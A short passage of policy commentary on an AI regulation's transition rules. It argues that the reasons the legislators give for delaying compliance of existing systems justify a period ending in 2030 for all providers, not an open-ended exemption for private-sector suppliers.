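The legislators say in the preamble that they want to give providers enough time and to clarify the rules for existing systems. Because the standards are late, some companies designed their systems before anyone could tell them what would be enough to comply, which is a good reason not to demand immediate compliance from them. Suddenly switching off a useful system could also harm the people who depend on it.

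But these reasons justify a transition period, not an open-ended exemption. The legislators evidently thought that public authorities' suppliers could comply by 2030, and they don't explain why a bank's supplier would need longer. Applying the 2030 deadline to everyone would give companies time to adapt and would remove most of the advantage of releasing early.
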